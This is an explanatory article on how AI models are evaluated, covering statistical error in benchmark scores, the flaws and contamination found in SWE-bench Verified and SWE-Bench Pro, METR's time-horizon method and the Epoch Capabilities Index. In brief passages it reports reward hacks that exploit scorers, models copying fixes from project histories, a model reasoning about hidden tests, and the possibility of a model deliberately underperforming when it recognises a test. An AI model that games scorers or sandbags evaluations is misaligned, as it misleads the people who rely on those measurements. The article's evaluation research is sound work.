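Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, because people care about the skill and not about those particular questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool, is then

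SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now suppose a rival scores 77%. If we know only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −2 to +8, so the rival might be the better model. But both models took the same tasks, and we can compare them task by task:

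| | Model B solves it | Model B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves it | 370 | 30 |
| Model A fails it | 15 | 85 |

The models had the same result on 455 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 45, which are 9% of the total. The standard error of the paired difference is √((0.09 − 0.03²) / 500), or 1.3 points, and the interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so Model A is probably better. Pairing helps because much of the uncertainty in each score comes from whether the sample happened to contain easy or hard tasks, which affects both models alike. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error, though it requires developers to publish results for each task, not just totals.

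These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when 500 tasks come from only 12 projects. A model familiar with one project's code will tend to do well on all of that project's tasks. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the simple one.

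If each project in SWE-bench Verified supplied about 42 tasks and results within a project had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 41 × 0.05, or about 3. The standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 3.1, making the 95% interval about 6 points on each side. This estimate would still be rough because there are only 12 projects. Someone who cares only about those projects can ignore most of the correction, but it matters to most buyers of a coding tool because they work on other software.

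Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 1,000 independent questions. With 500 questions, the smallest gap detectable at that rate is about 4 points, and developers have often announced smaller gains.

Scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses ten times each on all 500 tasks, at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

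Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and in one harness it cut a model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had warned against this shortcut because it changes the behaviour being tested. Repeating the runs works better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Repeating runs does not, however, reduce the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. Many evaluators still understate their error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

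### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

Better statistics cannot correct for a benchmark that grades answers wrongly. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

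"Narrow" tests, which require details that a correct solution doesn't need, affected 35.5% of the tasks. In one task, the model must change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. "Wide" tests, which check for behaviour that isn't in the description, affected 18.8%. In one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them, but the model must pass the tests for all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

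OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test tasks or answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around that time, and a prediction that "hidden tests" would check for the new behaviour. The model therefore used knowledge from outside the task and treated the task as a test.

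To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI published examples, not the share of tasks that each model could recall, so nobody can subtract the effect of contamination from the scores.

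The audit allows a rough check on later scores. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, or 82 tasks. If nobody could solve those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scores 95% passes about 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes or been good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do. Either way, the last 10 points or so are poor evidence of ordinary programming skill.

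Anthropic has argued that memory does not explain its models' gains. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. That model checked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This is a sensible screen for copying, but it could easily miss a case like `edit_only`, where one useful fact came from memory and the model wrote the rest itself.

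### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

OpenAI's audit started from tasks that a model kept failing. It could find tests that reject good patches, but it was badly placed to find tests that accept bad ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for those in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone submits to a project, and maintainers "merge" it if they accept it.)

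METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They did not know whether a person or a model had written any given patch. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks scored 50%.

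On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points lower than the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem at all.

The study has weaknesses that could bias its results in either direction. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse. But METR told them not to ask for new tests, which real projects often require, and this made the models look better. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It also found that acceptance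 had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result disappeared when it counted only the models that led the field at release.

One of METR's findings is compatible with OpenAI's audit, although the two seem to conflict. The maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. The projects also differed from those in OpenAI's published examples, and a patch that fails a flawed test may still be wrong. Even so, METR's result makes it hard to believe that unfair tests caused most failures across the whole benchmark.

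### How common saturation is

By 2026 the best models were close to the top of SWE-bench Verified, and a benchmark that no longer separates the best systems is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and calculated

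saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are equal, 0.37 when they differ by one standard error and 0.02 when they differ by two. A benchmark counted as highly saturated if its index was 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 were.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Treating 500 questions as 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With all 500 questions, the error is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which they would class as low. When they tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed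 in the same category. The "nearly half" figure is therefore much less secure than the comparisons between benchmarks.

Lower saturation was most consistently associated with newer benchmarks and benchmarks with more questions. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller error, but it is also real, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. Benchmarks curated by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Experts screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but did not write them for the benchmark.

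Benchmarks with open-ended answers or varied wording lasted no longer than those with multiple-choice answers or templated questions. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but mostly because they were newer. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but it is plausible. Private data keeps models from memorising the answers, but models can still get better at the task, and developers can still train them for that kind of question.

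Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly and deciding in advance when to retire them. Refreshing does not always prevent saturation. LiveBench's makers update it to limit contamination, but it had a saturation index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation of a valid benchmark is good news, because it means models can do the task. With SWE-bench Verified, the faulty tests and contamination make that conclusion unsafe. Another response to saturation is to combine saturated benchmarks with harder ones into a longer scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

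### The replacements

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

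As before, most of the faults were tests that were too strict or checked for things the prompt left out, because these tasks also came from the history of real projects. This time the reviewers also found tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. A participant in the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

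OpenAI did not say which Pro tasks it found to be broken, although it had released all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every score should come with an audit trail, including the faults found and a second score on the clean tasks. He would apply this to companies' internal tests too, such as the "Expert-SWE" benchmark, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks. He is right that a private test replaces contamination with a different problem, which is that outsiders cannot inspect it.

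Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tries to avoid most of these faults. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks for 87 projects in 11 programming languages, so clustering is much less of a problem. Before release, the reference solution had to score 100%, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing had to score zero. The zero-score checks matter because some benchmarks would fail them. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Nearly half of Pigott's tasks also come with alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive patches that the scorer must classify correctly. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

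Building the test this carefully kept it small. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, averaged over five runs, but the difference is not statistically significant. Pigott also chose the tasks because current models found them hard, which lowers those models' scores and could make later models look better by comparison.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from private businesses, which should prevent contamination almost completely. But its ten tasks are too few to represent all of software engineering, and the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 15 points. The 640 scored runs average out much of the variation between attempts, but they do not reduce this error. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Real-SWE with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra beat it by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

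## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of human tasks

A percentage score on a coding benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review AI-written patches, reports results in human working time instead. It times skilled people on each task, then works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. Unlike a percentage, which stops at 100, the time horizon can keep rising as long as METR can supply longer tasks.

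A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. The name misleads people into thinking that the model works for two hours, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. It contains 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five optimisation problems from machine-learning research, called RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest are like looking up a fact, and the longest take a person more than 20 hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

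METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. If METR has no usable human time for a task, it generally relies on an expert's estimate.

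To test a model, METR first adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which a model passes by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, and check that the model had a large enough budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would get too short a horizon, and the search for reward hacks wouldn't reveal it.

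METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds(success) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. The base-2 logarithm of the human time rises by one each time the human time doubles, so b is the drop in log-odds per doubling. This model is close to the item response model, with human time in place of difficulty.

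Suppose a model's curve has b = 0.6 and crosses 50% at 240 minutes. To reach 80%, the log-odds must rise by 1.39. Each halving of the task adds 0.6, so this takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings, and the 80% horizon is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. Other points on the same curve are:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 4.6 | 99% |
| 48 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
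| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The first row helps explain why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many tasks of around a minute, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 80% horizon also depends on the slope, b. If b were 1.2, the 50% horizon could still be 240 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be 108 minutes. A buyer therefore can't judge from the 50% horizon alone how dependable a model is on shorter work.

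METR calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting time horizon estimates.

### How the doubling time changed

METR introduced the method in a March 2025 paper that used 170 tasks. Across leading models from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of just under an hour.

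METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The switch made little difference overall, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with METR's old software.

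| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

For models from before 2023, METR had to reuse its old estimates, which helps explain why the first row didn't change. In the second row, growth was faster because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

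Forecasts also depend on which year the trend starts. The table implies that horizons grow less than fourfold a year if the trend starts in 2019, but seventeenfold if it starts in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the update, put the current pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

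### Running out of long tasks

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, longer than most of those tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

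The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because, when a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate drops below half. If a random redraw omits the few long tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve may not cross 50% until well beyond the suite's longest task, which is under 30 hours long.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much the estimates depend on statistical choices. METR had just corrected a fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry also found that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay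 shallow to fit those failures and could drop more steeply for long tasks. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by nearly five hours (40%), to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were probably legitimate.

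The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high, so the noise probably exaggerates the longest horizons. Using one method, Barry estimated that the leading models' 50% horizons should be reduced by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Most of these changes stay within the published intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

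In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's online summary *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five tasks of that length in the suite. METR had no robust figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next suite, TH2, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. It came with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original figure was seven months, but some news reports gave it as four, which makes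 the pace look almost constant.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1, so it isn't clear evidence of further acceleration. It also means the slowdown forecast in the forum post had not appeared by November.

The update allows a rough test of the trend's predictive validity. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours more than a month before the year ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time of the forecast, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A year's growth from there gives 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days and 92 hours with 89 days.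 The 131-day estimate was closest, but this is only one outcome, measured with different tasks, and nobody had a good way to tell in January which rate to trust.

METR also reports an index called the MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from December about OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss. Perplexity had departed from its earlier trend, but the MCI and the Epoch Capabilities Index had not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. If this is right, a developer could forecast a model's loss correctly and still misjudge what the model can do when allowed a lot of output.

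Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores that depend on the opinions of METR's staff are harder to reproduce than automatic scores. But these tasks are closer to research, where choosing a direction may matter more than carrying out a well-specified job. Developers also can't easily train models on work whose success is slow or difficult to check.

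### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption in an October reanalysis of 26 AI models and the 228 tasks. Their simpler version replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, f, called a spline:

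log-odds(success) = a − b × f(log₂(human time))

Each AI model has its own a, which represents its ability, but all of them share b and f. The spline can bend but never decrease, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. A second version also lets individual tasks and task families be harder or easier than expected for their length.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a model that can do four-minute tasks can do 15-minute tasks almost as well. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

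To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They kept each family together so that the curves weren't tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit them. They compared the curves with a straight-line fit with one slope for every model, which Barry had found to predict better than METR's usual method. Both spline versions beat it on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the noise. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model without success. Sharing one curve probably helped because results from all 26 models determine its shape.

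This weakens some claims about steady doubling. Time Horizon 1.1 cut the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, which adds about 0.6 of a doubling to the growth since 2023. On the new curve, tasks of those two lengths are almost equally hard. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore begins where a small change in ability, or a small error in measuring it, moves the horizon most. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They also warn that the curve relating time to difficulty could bend again beyond 30 hours. Researchers need to check the new long tasks in the same way before treating each further doubling as an equal gain in ability.

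Release dates play no part in fitting the curves, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their rescaled estimates of ability matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). The steady upward trend is therefore fairly secure, but the labels in minutes and hours are less so, and METR's plot may be a better record of ability on these tasks than of human time.

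Their analysis takes the human times as given, although experts supplied the values for 29% of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested that assumption. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the growth rate would be the same.

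An error that changes with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger people had attempted them, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with the others, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot suggests.

### Can a model with an eight-hour horizon do a day's work?

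Critics object that METR chose the kind of work that suits AI best, namely self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. It replies that time horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, although from very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

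That reply works only where human time predicts which tasks are hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR itself found a low correlation between human time and AI difficulty for tasks that involve understanding video. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of job tasks. In such fields, researchers can still calculate a horizon, but it doesn't describe a recognisable boundary between what a model can and can't do. The time horizon is a good unit for software, but there is much less evidence that it works for tasks in general.

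Human baseline times also depend on who is timed and which attempts are counted. Someone who has maintained a program for years may fix in ten minutes a bug that takes a newcomer two hours. METR's contractors are newcomers to every task, so METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in their own job. It suggests comparing a model with a new hire or a freelance contractor. Discarding failed attempts makes the times too short, because the people who gave up would often have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. These biases don't cancel out, because the first comes from the choice of worker and the second from errors in measuring how long that worker takes.

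A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people eight hours. The most common misreading is that it can do a day's work, but most jobs require a higher success rate. The model's successes also aren't spread evenly over the tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. Every run had the same result in 83% of the combinations of model and task, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

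Trying again therefore helps less than the headline figure suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. If the model always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, that falls to 58%. Someone who knows which tasks the model always completes could still hand those over entirely, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

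METR also publishes 80% horizons in response to the complaint about reliability. These are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, and METR expects the same pattern at higher reliability levels. METR agrees with its critics on whether a model can do a job, since most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score. When METR had AI work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. The gap may be wider inside companies. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

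## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting many tests on one scale

METR's time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, which METR has to keep extending as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead reuses existing results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, which lets it compare models that were never run on the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their own versions. Anthropic's was the main public evidence for a November 2026 estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

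### From benchmark scores to a scale

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is close to the item response model, but it predicts the average score on a whole benchmark, not success on one question. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

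The paper puts GPT-5 at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2, GPT-5 should score σ(2 × 0.65), or 79%, and GPT-4 should score σ(2 × −0.40), or 31%. On easier and harder benchmarks with the same slope, the gap looks very different:

| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 2.0 | 31% | 79% | 48 points |
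| 3.5 | 2% | 15% | 13 points |

Comparing models from different eras requires other models that took both old and new tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a new one, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two units below the new one's. The new model is therefore four units more capable than the old one. Errors in the third model's scores would distort this estimate. If contamination had raised its score on the new benchmark from 12% to 27%, the estimated gap would shrink to three units.

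Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap between benchmarks. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit.

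The zero point is arbitrary, as in the item response model, and so is the unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 public points. Saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

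The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Because the method uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. An index with many coding benchmarks will mostly measure coding. Many of the scores also come from outside Epoch, where different testers used different harnesses. The index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and low scores give little information about where the 50% point lies.

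### Checking the index against other measurements

If the index measures something real, it should predict results that it was not built from. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the others. The R² was 0.85, and the line is equivalent to

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

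For GPT-4 this gives 3.8 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 5.4 and its revised one of 3.5. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse. Only 18 of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data to test, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average would have been more accurate.

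The index also allows a rough forecast. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and 15 months at that rate would bring the best model to about 3.34 in November 2026. The formula converts that to a time horizon of 38 hours, with a range of 24 to 66 hours across the interval. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra that month was about 40 hours. The match is partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but a forecast from late 2025 data could easily have been wrong by a factor of three.

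Predictions of individual benchmark scores were decent too. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures partly measure fit rather than prediction, because the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness". A single number doesn't show these differences,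 which matter to anyone choosing a model for a particular job. Later work replaces the single number with a profile of many abilities.

Researchers can use the scale to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, in which the training recipe stayed the same while the size varied. On average, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 units. Any gain at the frontier beyond what added compute explains must come from better algorithms or data, and this came to about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. But the plausible range ran from no fall to fiftyfold, mostly because the measured effect of compute differed across the three families, so the index is much better for tracking the overall pace of progress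 than for separating its causes.

### Detecting an acceleration

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up once AI systems do much of the research. Ho and colleagues tested whether the index would show this. They simulated a world in which capability growth suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores from it, and fitted two straight lines, placing the bend where the fit was best. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% with some combinations of noise and observation period. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof of an acceleration.

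On real data, the method found that growth sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted the following months. It used the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three had accelerated. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reported that the public index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models.

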